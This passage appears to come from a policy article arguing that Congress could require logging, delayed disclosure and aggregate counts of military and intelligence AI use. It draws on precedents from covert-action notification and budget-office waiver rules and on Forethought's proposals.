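Speed also matters, because the crew of an air-defence system can't ask a judge for permission while a missile is approaching. Forethought accepts that some of its rules might slow the government's adoption of AI, and that protecting democracy is of little use if the country loses to a foreign rival.

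These are good reasons to limit who can read a log and to delay its release, but not to avoid keeping one. Recording a request takes almost no time, and the air-defence crew's log can wait until the missile is gone. Covert operations are at least as sensitive, and they already leave a record. The president must approve each one in writing beforehand, or put the approval in writing within 48 hours if there is no time, and must inform the intelligence committees. In exceptional cases, the president can limit this notice to eight congressional leaders. A law on AI could similarly require the military to log every use at once, report serious incidents to a small group within days and give auditors the full record later.

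Urgent warnings can also travel quickly through secret channels. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a system the United States set up in 1959 to get critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, the system cut the time these messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar channel could carry an automatic alarm to Congress.

The budget office's rules offer a smaller example of partial disclosure about secret uses. When an agency waives a safeguard for a high-impact use that it keeps out of the public inventory, it must still publish how many uses have waivers and how many requirements it waived for each. The intelligence agencies are exempt, but the Pentagon apparently isn't. Congress could ask for similar counts of military AI use, such as how often software proposed a target and how often a person rejected it. An enemy would learn little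 from yearly totals. Legislators would learn from a rejection rate near zero that human review had become a formality.

A president is unlikely to accept these requirements voluntarily. Forethought points out that Congress must pass bills for the military and the intelligence agencies every year, which gives it regular chances to attach conditions. The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterm elections gives legislators more reason to examine a Republican president's use of AI, but the president could still veto a bill. Members of both parties might find logging easier to accept if it began in January 2029, since neither party can yet be sure who will hold the presidency then.
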